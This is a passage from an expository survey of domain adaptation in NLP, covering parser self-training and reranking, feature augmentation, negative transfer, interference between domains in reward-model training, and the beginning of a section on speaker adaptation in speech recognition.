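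To measure the effect of vocabulary, they took the parser trained on Genia and made it treat as unknown every word that the news parser did not know. This raised the number of unknown words in the test set from 1,970 to 8,253, out of 35,639, but lowered the score by only 0.11 points.

Yu and colleagues then compared the parsers' features. Each feature is a pattern, such as one noun depending on another noun to its right, with a weight that counts for or against a link. They first restricted both parsers to their shared features, then also deleted those whose weights had opposite signs in the two domains.

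| Unlabelled score on Genia | Trained on news | Trained on Genia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic word-class tags | 81.80% | 88.80% | 7.00 |
| Correct tags | 85.16% | 89.58% | 4.42 |
| Correct tags, shared features only | 84.63% | 89.15% | 4.52 |
| Correct tags, shared features without opposite signs | 85.94% | 89.00% | 3.06 |

Giving both parsers the same features did not narrow the gap. Deleting the features that pointed in opposite directions closed about a third of it and improved the news parser, even though it had less information. In a separate test, 16% of the shared features behaved significantly differently in the two domains. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is shared features behaving differently, rather than missing words or features.

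This supports Dredze and colleagues, with two qualifications. First, unknown words still reduce parsing accuracy indirectly, by causing tagging errors. A tagger trained on news got only 86% of the tags in Genia right, and Yu and colleagues attribute much of the error to unknown and ambiguous words. Tagging errors account for about 2.6 of the 7 points lost in the first row. Second, features can behave differently even when the annotation guidelines are the same. Yu and colleagues trace most of the errors in noun phrases and coordination to Genia's annotation standards, but trace other errors to its many brackets and incomplete sentences. They do not measure how much of the loss comes from each source.

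### Small gains, and the value of target labels

Some teams improved on their own starting points. Sagae and Tsujii trained two parsers on news, ran both on unlabelled abstracts, and added the sentences on which they agreed completely to the training data. On the biomedical development set, each parser alone scored between 78% and 79%, and the adapted parser scored 82.1%. But Sagae and Tsujii also report 81.9% for a combination of parsers that used no target text, so most of the improvement was available without adaptation. Attardi and colleagues learned rules for correcting their parser's mistakes and gained 0.42 points. Kawahara and Uchimoto added 18,000 of their parser's own analyses, selected for reliability, and went from 83.58% to 84.12%, a gain of 27 words in the test set. Their result is better evidence that unlabelled text helps than the contest itself provided, because their parser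 was already strong at the start.

Entrants who brought existing parsers, often built on hand-written grammars, faced another form of the guideline problem. Their best labelled score on chemistry was 78.48%, about two to three points below the leading entrants who used only the contest's data and so had trained on its annotation. Nivre (2007), in *Data-Driven Dependency Parsing across Languages and Domains*, judged that their main difficulty was converting their output to that annotation, more than the new domain itself. Watson and Briscoe (2007), in *Adapting the RASP System for the CoNLL07 Domain-Adaptation Task*, report the same difficulty as their main finding, though they still gained significantly on biomedical text by training on unlabelled data.

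Dredze and colleagues expected that parser adaptation might still be possible if both domains used the same annotation scheme. The alternative was to write rules for biomedical noun phrases by hand, which they found unsatisfying because someone would have to do it again for every new domain. Petrov and McDonald's *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* describes a later contest whose organisers chose source and target data that shared an annotation scheme.

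A few target labels can replace some of that handwork. Yu and colleagues used the news parser's mistakes on annotated target sentences to train a parser to recognise which of the news parser's decisions were unreliable. With the contest's 200 biomedical sentences, this raised the score on chemistry from 83.66% to 83.96%, while Daumé's method lowered it to 83.34%. Dredze and colleagues had found the conflict by inspecting 200 sentences, but that was too few to repair much of it automatically. On Genia, with 500 to 2,000 annotated sentences, the method beat a parser trained on those sentences alone by more than 1.5 points.

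Two datasets can be labelled differently even when they nominally share guidelines. In *Domain Adaptation in Dependency Parsing via Transformation Based Error Driven Learning*, Mukherjee and Kübler (2018) moved a parser from the *Wall Street Journal* to spontaneous dialogues annotated with a variant of the same label set. Nine of the 31 relation labels in the dialogues never occurred in the news data, so a parser trained on news could not produce them. They compared the parser's output with a small set of annotated dialogues and learned rules for replacing wrong labels, based on the word, its head and its dependents. The rules raised accuracy by about ten points, and some introduced labels the parser had never seen.

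## Parsers trained on their own output, from newspapers to fiction and the web

In self-training, a model supplies some of its own training labels. A parser trained on annotated sentences analyses a large amount of unlabelled text, and the researcher then retrains it on the annotated sentences plus its own analyses, which are treated as correct. The winning entry in the 2007 contest used a version of this method with two parsers.

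It is not obvious that a parser can learn anything from its own output. Suppose a construction appears ten times in the training data, with one analysis in six cases and another in the other four, and nothing else indicates which is right. The parser will choose the more common analysis in all of the next 1,000 cases. Adding these to the training data and retraining raises its estimated probability for that analysis from 60% to 99.6%, but it still makes the same mistakes.

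Most experiments on this question used constituency parsers, which divide a sentence into nested phrases instead of linking each word to a head. In "children read long books", for example, the noun phrase "long books" is part of the verb phrase "read long books". The usual measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the parser's phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct phrases that the parser finds).

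Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, ran his parser on about 30 million words of unannotated *Wall Street Journal* text and retrained it on the output. Accuracy on newspaper text rose by about 0.4 points, to just over 87%. Several later papers cite this as no gain, which is slightly unfair, but the gain was small for that much text.

Steedman, Osborne and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets*, started with only 500 annotated newspaper sentences. In each round their parser analysed 30 new sentences, and they added the 20 most probable analyses to its training data. Its score barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.3. They then tried co-training, in which two parsers with different kinds of grammar each trained on the other's most confident analyses, and the same parser's score rose from 74.4 to 76.9. Co-training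 also worked across domains. They trained on 1,000 annotated sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose whose annotated part is mostly fiction. Co-training on unlabelled newspaper text then raised the score on newspapers from 73.6 to 76.8. A parser trained on 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences without co-training still did better, scoring 78.6.

The team's *CLSP WS-02 Final Report* (Steedman, Baker and colleagues, 2003) argues that data which "merely confirms a parser's existing view" can do little beyond improving some of its counts. But the procedure was also at fault. In *Self-Training for Enhancement and Domain Adaptation of Statistical Parsers*, Reichart and Rappoport (2007) repeated it, using the human annotations to pick the most accurate analyses, and still found no gain. When they instead parsed a much larger set of sentences in one go and kept every analysis,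 a parser with 500 annotated sentences reached 78.0. So the earlier failure had more to do with too little self-parsed text than with badly chosen analyses.

### A parser and a reranker

Reichart and Rappoport's parsers had been trained on few annotated sentences, so they had a lot of room to improve. *Effective Self-Training for Parsing* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reported the first clear success of self-training for a parser trained on the full 40,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* collection. In this system, a parser proposes its 50 most probable parses of a sentence, and a reranker picks one. The parser builds a tree piece by piece and can use only limited context at each step. The reranker works with complete trees, so it can use features that the parser cannot, such as the words on either side of a phrase boundary. It has about 1.3 million features, with weights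 learned from the same annotated sentences.

To self-train the system, McClosky and colleagues ran both parts on unannotated articles from the *Los Angeles Times*. They added the parses the reranker picked to the annotated *Wall Street Journal* sentences and retrained the first parser on the combination. They left the reranker as it was, because retraining it made no significant difference.

In a control experiment, the first parser was retrained on the parses it ranked highest itself instead of the reranker's choices. Its score on newspaper text fell from 90.3 to about 90.0, whereas retraining on the reranker's choices raised it to about 91.0. The sentences came from the same newspaper articles both times, and only the choice among the 50 parses differed.

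McClosky, Charniak and Johnson tested the system on the Brown corpus in a second paper, *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (2006). The table gives F-scores on that corpus with and without the reranker trained on news.

| Training data for the first parser | Parser alone | With the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated news | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Annotated news and self-parsed news | 87.1 | 87.8 |
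| Annotated Brown sentences | 86.7 | 88.2 |

A system with both parts trained on Brown scored 88.4. The news system started 5.5 points below that in-domain score and came within 0.6 points of it without using any annotated fiction.

This is a less pure case of adaptation than it looks, for two reasons. The parser trained on Brown sets a rather low ceiling, because its training set has only about 20,000 sentences, half as many as the news set. Also, the self-parsed text was about 2.5 million sentences of more news, not fiction, and the system improved on news too, where a similar version went from 91.3 to 92.1. McClosky and colleagues conclude that self-training had produced a better parser in general, but they had actually shown that a source-only baseline could be much stronger than researchers had assumed.

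The gains were smaller on text less like newspaper text. On Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, the reranker and self-training together raised the score from 74.0 to 77.0. McClosky and colleagues expected their best parser to do poorly on medical text too. They suggested self-training on a biology textbook as an intermediate step between newspapers and journal articles, but called the idea highly speculative.

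When McClosky and colleagues added automatically parsed sentences from Brown, the target domain, to the news data, the first parser alone improved from 84.8 to 85.6, but the full system with the reranker fell from 86.6 to 86.1. They could not explain the drop, though the small size of the Brown training set may have contributed. Foster, Wagner and colleagues (2007), in *Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British national corpus using in-domain self-training*, gave the same reranking parser one million self-parsed sentences from a large collection of British English. This raised the score by 1.7 points on the British text and 0.4 points on the *Wall Street Journal*.

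Adding too much self-parsed text can lower the score. Starting from a parser trained on annotated Brown sentences, 250,000 self-parsed news sentences raised the full system's score from 87.4 to 88.1, but 500,000 raised it only to 87.8. With annotated news and Brown sentences together, the score was 88.1 before any self-parsed text and 87.7 after 500,000 sentences. McClosky and colleagues attribute this to the self-parsed news outweighing the more accurate counts from human annotation. Counting each annotated sentence several times should prevent this.

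### What the second model contributes

A second model can help when it makes different mistakes from the first. The workshop report by Steedman and colleagues illustrates this with two imaginary programs that sort basketballs from baseballs, one by colour and one by size. The first may mislabel a basketball of an unusual colour, but the second will label it correctly, and the first can learn from that label. If both sorted by colour, both could mislabel the basketball.

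The reranker is only partly independent in this sense. It learned from the same annotated sentences as the parser and can only choose among parses the parser proposed. One of its features is the probability the parser assigned to each parse, so anything it adds must come from its other features.

McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2008), in *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?*, tested this by giving the reranker only some of its features during self-training. With only the features that the first parser already roughly captured, the final score on newspaper text was 90.4. With only the remaining features, it was 91.1, close to the 91.3 for the complete set. This fits the idea that the useful information is what the parser lacks. However, they also used the same restricted reranker when measuring the final score, so some of the difference may reflect a weaker reranker at that stage.

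They also ruled out the theory that a parser must reach a certain accuracy before training on its own output can improve it. A parser trained on a tenth of the annotated news improved from 85.8 to 87.7 without a reranker, while the more accurate parser trained on all of it gained nothing without one. New vocabulary was not the main benefit either. The self-parsed text contained more than 200,000 words that the annotated news did not, but the number of unknown words in a sentence was a poor predictor of improvement. New combinations of words predicted it better. McClosky and colleagues wrote that they still lacked a complete explanation.

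The best evidence that the second model isn't essential comes from Sagae (2010), *Self-Training without Reranking for Parser Domain Adaptation*. Sagae had the same first parser annotate 320,000 sentences from twentieth-century novels, which are much closer to the Brown corpus than newspaper articles are. He then retrained the parser on those annotations without reranking them.

| F-score of the first parser alone | Brown | *Wall Street Journal* |
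|---|---|---|
| Annotated news only | 83.6 | 89.1 |
| With novels, parser's own choices | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| With novels, reranker's choices | 86.0 | 88.8 |

Most of the gain on Brown did not require a reranker. When Sagae applied the reranker to the final output, the score was nearly the same whether he had also used it during self-training (87.17) or not (87.12). Huang and Harper (2009), in *Self-Training PCFG Grammars with Latent Annotations Across Languages*, had already found that a different type of parser could improve by training on its own output without a second model, even with a large annotated set.

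I think the results depend on how much the added data contains that is new to the parser. A parser that has learned from 40,000 annotated news sentences already handles most news well, so it gains little from unannotated news except the reranker's corrections. Novels are full of words and constructions that newspapers rarely use, and the parser will get many of them right by itself. As Sagae points out, these correct analyses can outweigh the errors so long as the errors are not all systematic. A second model then helps but isn't necessary. Where the parser is consistently wrong, as with the enzyme names in the 2007 contest, training on its own output would only reinforce the mistake, and so would training on the output of a second model that learned from the same annotation. A reward model that labelled new preference pairs for its own training would reinforce its consistent mistakes in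 the same way.

Sagae also tested whether better parses helped a semantic role labeller, a program that works out who did what to whom in a sentence. With his self-trained parser, the labeller's score on Brown rose by about four points from 64.75. It did better with his parser than with the self-trained parser of McClosky and colleagues, even though theirs had the higher F-score. So the F-score was not a reliable guide to which parser would be more useful.

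Despite such results, Attardi and Simi (2012), in *Active Learning for Domain Adaptation of Dependency Parsing on Legal Texts*, judged that self-training inside a reranking parser was the only fully unsupervised method that had proved effective for adapting parsers. They had people annotate selected legal sentences instead. Their judgment seems too harsh given what Sagae had found, but a much larger test took place the same year.

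### The 2012 web-parsing task

Petrov and McDonald organised a contest in parsing web text, which drew 20 systems from 11 research sites. Entrants received about 30,000 annotated *Wall Street Journal* sentences and unlabelled text from five kinds of web writing. They could use annotated emails and blogs during development but not to train the final system. Each system was tested on newsgroup posts, reviews of local businesses, and questions and answers from Yahoo! Answers, and had to handle all three.

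The organisers took care to avoid the main problem of 2007. They used a newer version of the *Wall Street Journal* annotation, which follows the same standards as the web annotation and treats noun phrases quite differently from the original. But the annotators had marked phrases, and the dependency parsers needed links between words. These links came from an automatic converter built mainly for newspaper text. The converter relied on an "and" or "or" to recognise a list. Many lists on the web have neither, so it often labelled the items as if each restated the one before.

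These errors were common in the web test data and rare in the training data, so a dependency parser lost marks for analysing such a list correctly. Constituency parsers avoided this penalty because the organisers ran their output through the same converter, which made the same errors there as in the answer key. Petrov and McDonald call this a "spurious domain shift". In effect, the conversion software slightly changed a labelling rule after people had agreed on the guidelines.

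*Graphs for SANCL-2012 web parsing results* (2012), a blog post that re-analysed the scores, estimates that constituency parsers were 1.6 points more accurate on the web than dependency parsers with the same newswire score. According to the post, this could be because the constituency parsers had learned more about English grammar, or just because they benefited from the converter.

The table gives the average score over the three web domains and the score on newswire. Scores are F-scores for constituency parsers and labelled scores for dependency parsers.

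| System | Web | Newswire |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency baseline, trained on news only | 77.1 | 88.2 |
| Best constituency system on the web | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| Dependency baseline, trained on news only | 78.8 | 89.4 |
| Best dependency system on the web | 83.5 | 89.7 |
| Best dependency system on newswire | 82.5 | 91.9 |

Most systems also tagged word classes less accurately on the web, getting 90% to 93% of words right, compared with about 97% on newswire. Petrov and McDonald give no score for a parser trained on annotated web text, so these results don't show how much of the remaining gap adaptation could have closed. Some of that gap may exist because web text, with its misspellings and sentence fragments, is harder to parse.

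### A better parser or an adapted one

One reading of the contest is that the way to parse the web is to build a better parser. Systems that did well on newswire generally did well on the web, and the top five in each track all combined several parsers. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology entered two closely related dependency systems, one of them adapted to the web. Adaptation barely changed the scores, which went from 82.54 to 82.63 on the web and from 91.88 to 91.82 on newswire.

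Petrov and McDonald disagree with this reading. They think the correlation is an artefact of the many combination systems, and point out that the best dependency system on the web came only seventh on newswire. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a parser didn't have to be mediocre on newswire to do well on the web. The same team, DCU-Paris13, also had the best constituency system, which came first on both the web and newswire. When the organisers converted its output to dependencies, it scored 83.8 on the web and 91.4 on newswire, beating the team's own dependency entry on both.

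*Stanford's System for Parsing the English Web* (McClosky, Che and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence for adaptation. The Stanford team self-trained the reranking parser on all five kinds of web text, weighted equally. With the reranker in use, the score rose from 79.4 to 81.1 on emails and from 85.4 to 85.6 on weblogs, and fell from 91.2 to 90.9 on newswire. The parser had become better at web text, as Sagae's had at fiction, and slightly worse at news. Without the reranker, self-training raised the weblog score by 2.2 points, so self-training and reranking were largely fixing the same errors there.

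The team also fed the output of this parser into a dependency parser as extra features. The dependency parser was better at links between nearby words, and the reranking parser at links between distant ones. The combination gained 1.2 points over the better of its two components on newswire, but only 0.3 on the web. Petrov and McDonald had left open whether combinations are particularly robust to a change of domain or are just better parsers, and this result fits the second explanation better.

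In constituency parsing, the best system's error rate was about 20% lower than the baseline's on newswire and 28% lower on the web. If general improvement cuts both error rates by about the same proportion, it explains most of the progress on the web, and adaptation explains perhaps a quarter or a third. That assumption is crude, and the two systems differ in many ways, but I would be surprised if adaptation explained more of the progress than general improvement did.

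Developers who tune a parser on newswire can't assume that its score on web text will improve too. As a reader commented on the blog post, good parsers tend to beat bad ones everywhere, but the settings that work best for one parser on news may not work best on the web. Petrov and McDonald thought that parsing the web as accurately as edited text would probably take both adaptation and more annotation. They doubted that annotation alone could keep up, because people keep finding new things to write about and new places to write.

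## When source data makes target results worse

Even when some of the target domain has been annotated, combining that data with the source data can give a worse model than discarding the source. In Daumé's biomedical experiment, the tagger trained on about 11,000 words of abstracts alone had an error rate of 4.15%. Adding about 950,000 tagged words of newspaper text to its training data raised the error rate to 5.43%.

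Daumé's explanation is that so much source data can "wash out" the target data. He tried giving each newspaper example a lower weight, tuned by cross-validation. This brought the error back down to 4.15%, no better than training without newspaper text.

### Three copies of every feature

Daumé's own method, feature augmentation, keeps all the data but lets the model learn partly different weights for each domain. It replaces every feature with a shared copy, a source-only copy and a target-only copy. If $x$ is the original list of features, source and target examples become

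$$\Phi_S(x) = (x,\, x,\, 0), \qquad \Phi_T(x) = (x,\, 0,\, x)$$

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on both sets together. Daumé's example has newspaper articles as the source and reviews of computer hardware as the target. "The" is a determiner in both, but "monitor" is more often a verb in the newspaper and a noun in the reviews. The tagger could learn these weights:

| | Shared copy | Newspaper copy | Hardware copy |
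|---|---|---|---|
| "the" as a determiner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "monitor" as a verb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "monitor" as a noun | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a hardware review, a feature's total weight is the sum of the weights on its shared and hardware copies. Many learning algorithms penalise large weights, which favours sharing. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. If a feature needs a total weight of 1 in both domains, the penalty is smallest, at 0.67, when the shared copy has a weight of 2/3 and each domain's own copy has 1/3. If the feature needs 1 in one domain and −1 in the other, the best weight for the shared copy is 0, and the penalty is 2. The model therefore treats the domains alike except where their labels conflict.

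In effect, the method adds the domain to the model's input, so one model can follow two labelling rules.

Daumé compared augmentation with several simple baselines, which he found surprisingly difficult to beat. One gives the target model the source model's prediction as an extra feature, and another averages the two models' predictions. He also tested an earlier method by Chelba and Acero, which trains on target data but penalises weights for moving away from those of the source model. The table gives error rates for biomedical tagging and for shallow parsing, which divides a sentence into short, non-nested phrases.

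| Error rate | Biomedical tagging | Parsing Switchboard | Parsing Brown section "cm" | Parsing all of Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 12.02% | 15.90% | 3.57% | 6.35% |
| Target only | 4.15% | 4.15% | 6.59% | 5.75% |
| Pooled | 5.43% | 4.50% | 3.14% | 4.80% |
| Pooled, with weights | 4.15% | 4.10% | 3.11% | 4.75% |
| Source prediction as a feature | 4.14% | 4.13% | 3.15% | 4.81% |
| Averaged predictions | 3.95% | 4.09% | 3.31% | 4.72% |
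| Chelba and Acero | 3.99% | 3.60% | 4.08% | 4.72% |
| Augmentation | 3.61% | 3.51% | 4.89% | 4.65% |

Augmentation came first, or within 0.02 points of first, in 12 of Daumé's 20 tests. The other eight were individual sections of the Brown corpus. Plain pooling beat augmentation on all eight, and on five, augmentation did worse than the source-only model, which used no target labels.

Daumé hypothesizes that augmentation fails where a source-only model already beats a target-only one, because the domains are then too similar for separate weights to help. This is plausible, because when he tested on one Brown section, the other seven were among the sources. The method also copies each feature once for every domain and once for a shared version, so ten domains produced eleven copies, with less data for each.

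When Daumé merged the Brown sections into one domain, augmentation again performed best. However, merging also enlarged the target training set and reduced the number of feature copies to four, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. One name-finding task is also an exception to the hypothesis, because the source-only model beat the target-only model (2.49% error against 2.95%) and augmentation still did better than both, at 1.76%. The test sets were also small; on "cm", augmentation made 78 errors and pooling made 50.

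### What counts as negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a formal definition. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data available for training, and $R_T$ the expected error on the target. The negative transfer gap is

$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big) - R_T\big(A(\emptyset,T)\big)$$

Negative transfer occurs when this gap is positive, meaning that the same algorithm would have done better without the source data.

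Negative transfer has to be defined for a particular algorithm. If one compared the best possible algorithm with source data to the best possible one without, the gap could never be positive, because an algorithm can always ignore the source. If one instead compared a particular algorithm with the best possible target-only algorithm, a weak algorithm would show negative transfer even if it ignored the source. On the same data in Daumé's biomedical experiment, the gap is 1.28 points for pooling and −0.54 for augmentation.

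This definition misses cases where the adapted model does worse than the source-only model. On the "cm" section, augmentation's gap is −1.70 points, so by this measure the source data helped. But a team that already had the source-only model, with its 3.57% error, would have got worse results by labelling target text and switching to augmentation.

Whether source data appears to help or hurt can also depend on the score used. Watanabe, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2016), in *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation*, adapted Daumé's augmentation idea to networks that generate image captions. Their source data was about 79,000 images of everyday subjects, and their target data was 3,806 images of food. Compared with training on food alone, pooling the two sets lowered BLEU-4 from 24.0 to 23.7 and METEOR from 20.9 to 20.2, but raised CIDEr, the measure that agrees best with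 human judgements, from 35.8 to 39.9. Augmentation beat pooling on all three.

### More target labels can make source data harmful

An early experiment closely resembles learning one person's preferences from another's. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) collected decisions about meeting invitations from 21 people, eight in a military exercise and 13 at universities. Their model used a person's calendar, the inviter and the meeting to predict whether that person would accept. It learned from 2 to 32 of the person's own decisions, plus all the decisions of someone else.

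Rosenstein and colleagues found that adding another person's data improved predictions for the target person when the two were similar and made them worse when they were dissimilar. They also built a model with separate but linked parameters for the two people. It almost always did at least as well as simply pooling their data, but for many pairs it did worse than training on the target person alone. Both the benefits and the harm shrank as the number of target examples grew.

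Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained image classifiers on Amazon product photos and tested them on digital camera photos. They degraded the source data by distorting a share of the images and giving random labels to an equal share, chosen independently. Their algorithm also trained its internal features to be similar in the two domains. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points, and positive numbers mean the source data did harm.

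| Share of target training images with labels | Clean source | 30% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 90% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

With no target labels, a target-only model can only guess, so even a model trained on badly corrupted source data beats it. Each additional label makes the target-only model harder to beat, but labels can also help an algorithm identify which source data to ignore. The model with linked parameters could do that, while the one in the table could not discount individual source examples. The two studies are therefore compatible, though neither gives a number of labels beyond which source data should be dropped.

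Wang and colleagues then added a component that gives each source example a weight based on how typical its image-label pair is of the target. This raised average accuracy by 14.6 points when 30% of the target images were labelled, and by 0.1 points when none were.

A separate test of input shift used webcam photos as the source because they resemble the target more closely. Even when every source image was distorted, the source data helped as long as the labels were correct, with a gap of −6.5 points. When 90% of the images were distorted and 90% of the labels were random, the gap was 8.2 points, so the wrong labels caused most of the harm. Random labels only roughly approximate raters who follow a different rule, because a consistent rule would push the model in one direction.

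### Weighting source examples with and without target labels

Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014), in *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, tested Jiang and Zhai's remedy for input shift on the newspaper and web text from the 2012 parsing contest. They trained a classifier to tell newspaper sentences from web sentences and weighted each newspaper sentence by its estimated probability of coming from the web. They tried this with words, clusters of similar words, and word classes from an online dictionary. None of the weightings significantly improved tagging in any of the five web domains.

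They then drew 500 sets of random weights from each of three distributions, and none gave a significant improvement either. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the effects of random weights mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of sentences. The draws were therefore unlikely to include a useful weighting even if one exists.

Their error analysis is the better evidence. Between 22% and 30% of the words in the web text did not occur in the training data, so no weighting could help with them. Most words the tagger knew had only one possible tag, so the weights could correct little. A dictionary of permitted tags, which helped only with unseen words, improved results in all five domains, raising accuracy on weblogs from 94.81% to 95.99%.

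Weights learned from target labels have done better with reward models. Driss, Frick and colleagues (*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, 2026) started with 155,577 preferences from Arena, a site where users compare chatbot answers. Their target was mathematics, science and coding questions whose answers were judged by qualified raters or automatic checkers. They calculated how a small change in each training example's weight would affect the trained model's loss on 6,796 labelled target pairs, then adjusted the weights to reduce that loss.

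On separate target pairs, this weighting reduced the loss by 15%, to 0.578, so the unweighted model's loss must have been about 0.68. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69. By this measure, the unweighted model had learned little from the general preferences that helped with technical questions. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters. Unlike the weights used by Plank and colleagues, these weights can reduce an example's influence because its label conflicts with the target, even if its text looks typical.

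### Interference between domains in reward models

A general-purpose reward model has to judge many kinds of response, so developers usually train it on mixed data. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, compared this with training specialist models and merging them. They used generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. Their 74,086 preference pairs covered mathematics, code and safety in almost equal shares.

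They trained one model on the pooled pairs by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict, and trained a specialist for each domain in the same way. They then merged the specialists by distillation. They had a new model write its own critiques and trained it to bring its probability for each word or word fragment closer to the one given by the specialist for the relevant domain.

On chat, which was outside the three training domains, the base model scored 59.43%, the pooled model 58.14%, and the merged model 60.98%. The pooled model's drop suggests that pooling did harm, but Su and colleagues did not test the specialists on chat, so narrow training of any kind could be the cause. In another of their tests, training on mathematics alone lowered the safety score from 71.89% to 68.92%. The chat differences are also small, and the results on creative writing were mixed. The pooled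 model beat the merged one by 67.72% to 64.96% when choosing between two responses, but lost by 47.02% to 52.32% when finding the best of several.

Adding the domains one at a time is a more direct test of interference. The pooled method's average mathematics score was 83.87% with mathematics alone, 84.71% after adding code and 81.76% after adding safety. But the safety data raised the code score from 70.50% to 71.75%, so the conflict was specific to certain pairs of domains. The three-point loss in mathematics is uncertain, because a similar gap appeared without any added domain. Su and colleagues describe the mathematics specialist and the pooled method with only mathematics data as the same kind of training, yet the specialist scored 86.91%, about three points higher.

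The strongest case of negative transfer comes from a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a safety test with 7,064 examples, the base model scored 78.38% and the safety specialist 78.95%, but the pooled model scored only 72.18%. Distillation recovered little of the loss, reaching 73.85%. But on a different safety test, the pooled model slightly outperformed the specialist, by 71.47% to 70.91%.

Separate training may not be the main reason for the merged model's advantage. The merged model scored 3.3 points higher than the pooled model, averaged over twelve tests. Mathematics critiques were so long that they made up 63% of the text, so one addition to the distillation method gave the three domains equal weight. Removing this weighting lowered the score by 1.9 points. Another addition, showing the specialists written grading criteria, raised the score by 1.7 points. Part of the apparent interference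 may therefore be the imbalance that Daumé had already seen in pooled data.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied a sharper conflict by training 54 small reward models on preferences for helpful responses, harmless responses, or both. They report that the mixed models often did worse than the specialists, but the specialists' scores need a closer look.

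| Accuracy | Harmlessness specialist | Helpfulness specialist | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse (XSTest) | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| Should answer (XSTest) | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| Should refuse dangerous requests | 95.78% | 0.22% | 41.56% |

The harmlessness specialist preferred refusals almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness specialist did the reverse. Averaged over the first two rows, the mixed model scored 75% and each specialist about 52%. Only the mixed model had learned to tell the two kinds of request apart. Its poor result on dangerous requests is still a serious loss, but the harmlessness specialist's blanket preference for refusing makes its score on those requests a misleading upper bound.

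Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. About half of the neurons most active in one specialist were also among the most active in the other. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activity tended to move the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions.

Other mixtures have not caused this problem. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared reward models trained on 10,000 preference pairs each. A model trained on half counselling and half general pairs had the best average accuracy across a counselling test and a general one, though averaging the two tests favours a mixture. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained language models directly on one set of preferences after another. Later training partly undid earlier training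 when the sets covered harmlessness and helpfulness, but improved on it when both sets rewarded accurate, relevant answers.

### What can be measured in advance

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) includes estimating the similarity between domains as one of its four families of remedies. The classifier-based distance needs no target labels and helps predict how much performance a source-only model will lose, but it is a poor guide to whether source data will hurt target results. For example, the distorted webcam photos looked unlike the target and still helped.

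A developer with labels from several domains can measure whether those domains conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares gradients, the directions in which each domain's data would change a model's parameters. If the gradients for mathematics and chat point in opposing directions, a step that improves one makes the other worse. In the paper's experiments, which trained language models rather than reward models, changing the proportion of data from each domain did not remove the interference.

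*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes another approach and has two reward models rank the same pairs of responses. Agreement near 50% means their preferences are unrelated, and agreement well below 50% means they are opposed. This requires no new human labels, but it can't show which model the target users would agree with. In the setting that Le and colleagues study, where no target preferences are available for training or tuning, nobody can calculate the negative transfer gap beforehand.

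A developer with some target labels can compare a source-only model with a target-only one, as Daumé did, and also test the pooled model. The number of labels limits how small a difference these tests can detect. With 200 labelled pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to notice if the target raters reverse most of the source raters' choices, but detecting a loss as small as the 1.3 points on chat could take several thousand pairs.

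## Speech recognition, from speaker adaptation to claims of human parity

Speaker adaptation is one of the clearest successes of domain adaptation. In the early 1990s, a speech recogniser trained on many people typically made two to three times as many errors as one trained only on the person using it. But a personal recogniser needed a lot of speech from that person, which made it impractical for many uses. In the terms of domain adaptation, the new speaker is the target domain, the general recogniser is the source-only baseline, and the personal recogniser is the in-domain ceiling. Two methods closed much of the gap between the two recognisers with a few minutes of the new speaker's speech.

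Both methods adjust the same kind of model. The recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and describes each frame with a few dozen numbers. For each speech sound, it has a set of bell-shaped probability distributions over those numbers, each centred on its mean. A new speaker's "ee" usually lies some distance from the means learned from other people, so adaptation moves the means.

Gauvain and Lee, in *MAP Estimation of Continuous Density HMM*, used maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which treats the existing model as prior knowledge and updates it with the new speech. The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the speaker's own frames:

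$$\mu' = \frac{\tau\,\mu + \sum_t c_t\,x_t}{\tau + \sum_t c_t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the old mean, $x_t$ is the speaker's frame at time $t$, and $c_t$ is the probability that this frame came from the distribution being adapted. The constant $\tau$ sets the weight of the old mean, counted in frames. If $\tau$ is 10, 10 frames move the mean halfway to the speaker's average, and 90 frames move it nine tenths of the way.

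Gauvain and Lee tested this on 12 speakers, using a standard task with a small vocabulary and a restricted grammar. The table shows the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong.

| Speech from the new speaker | None | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on that speaker alone | – | 31.5% | 12.1% | 3.5% |
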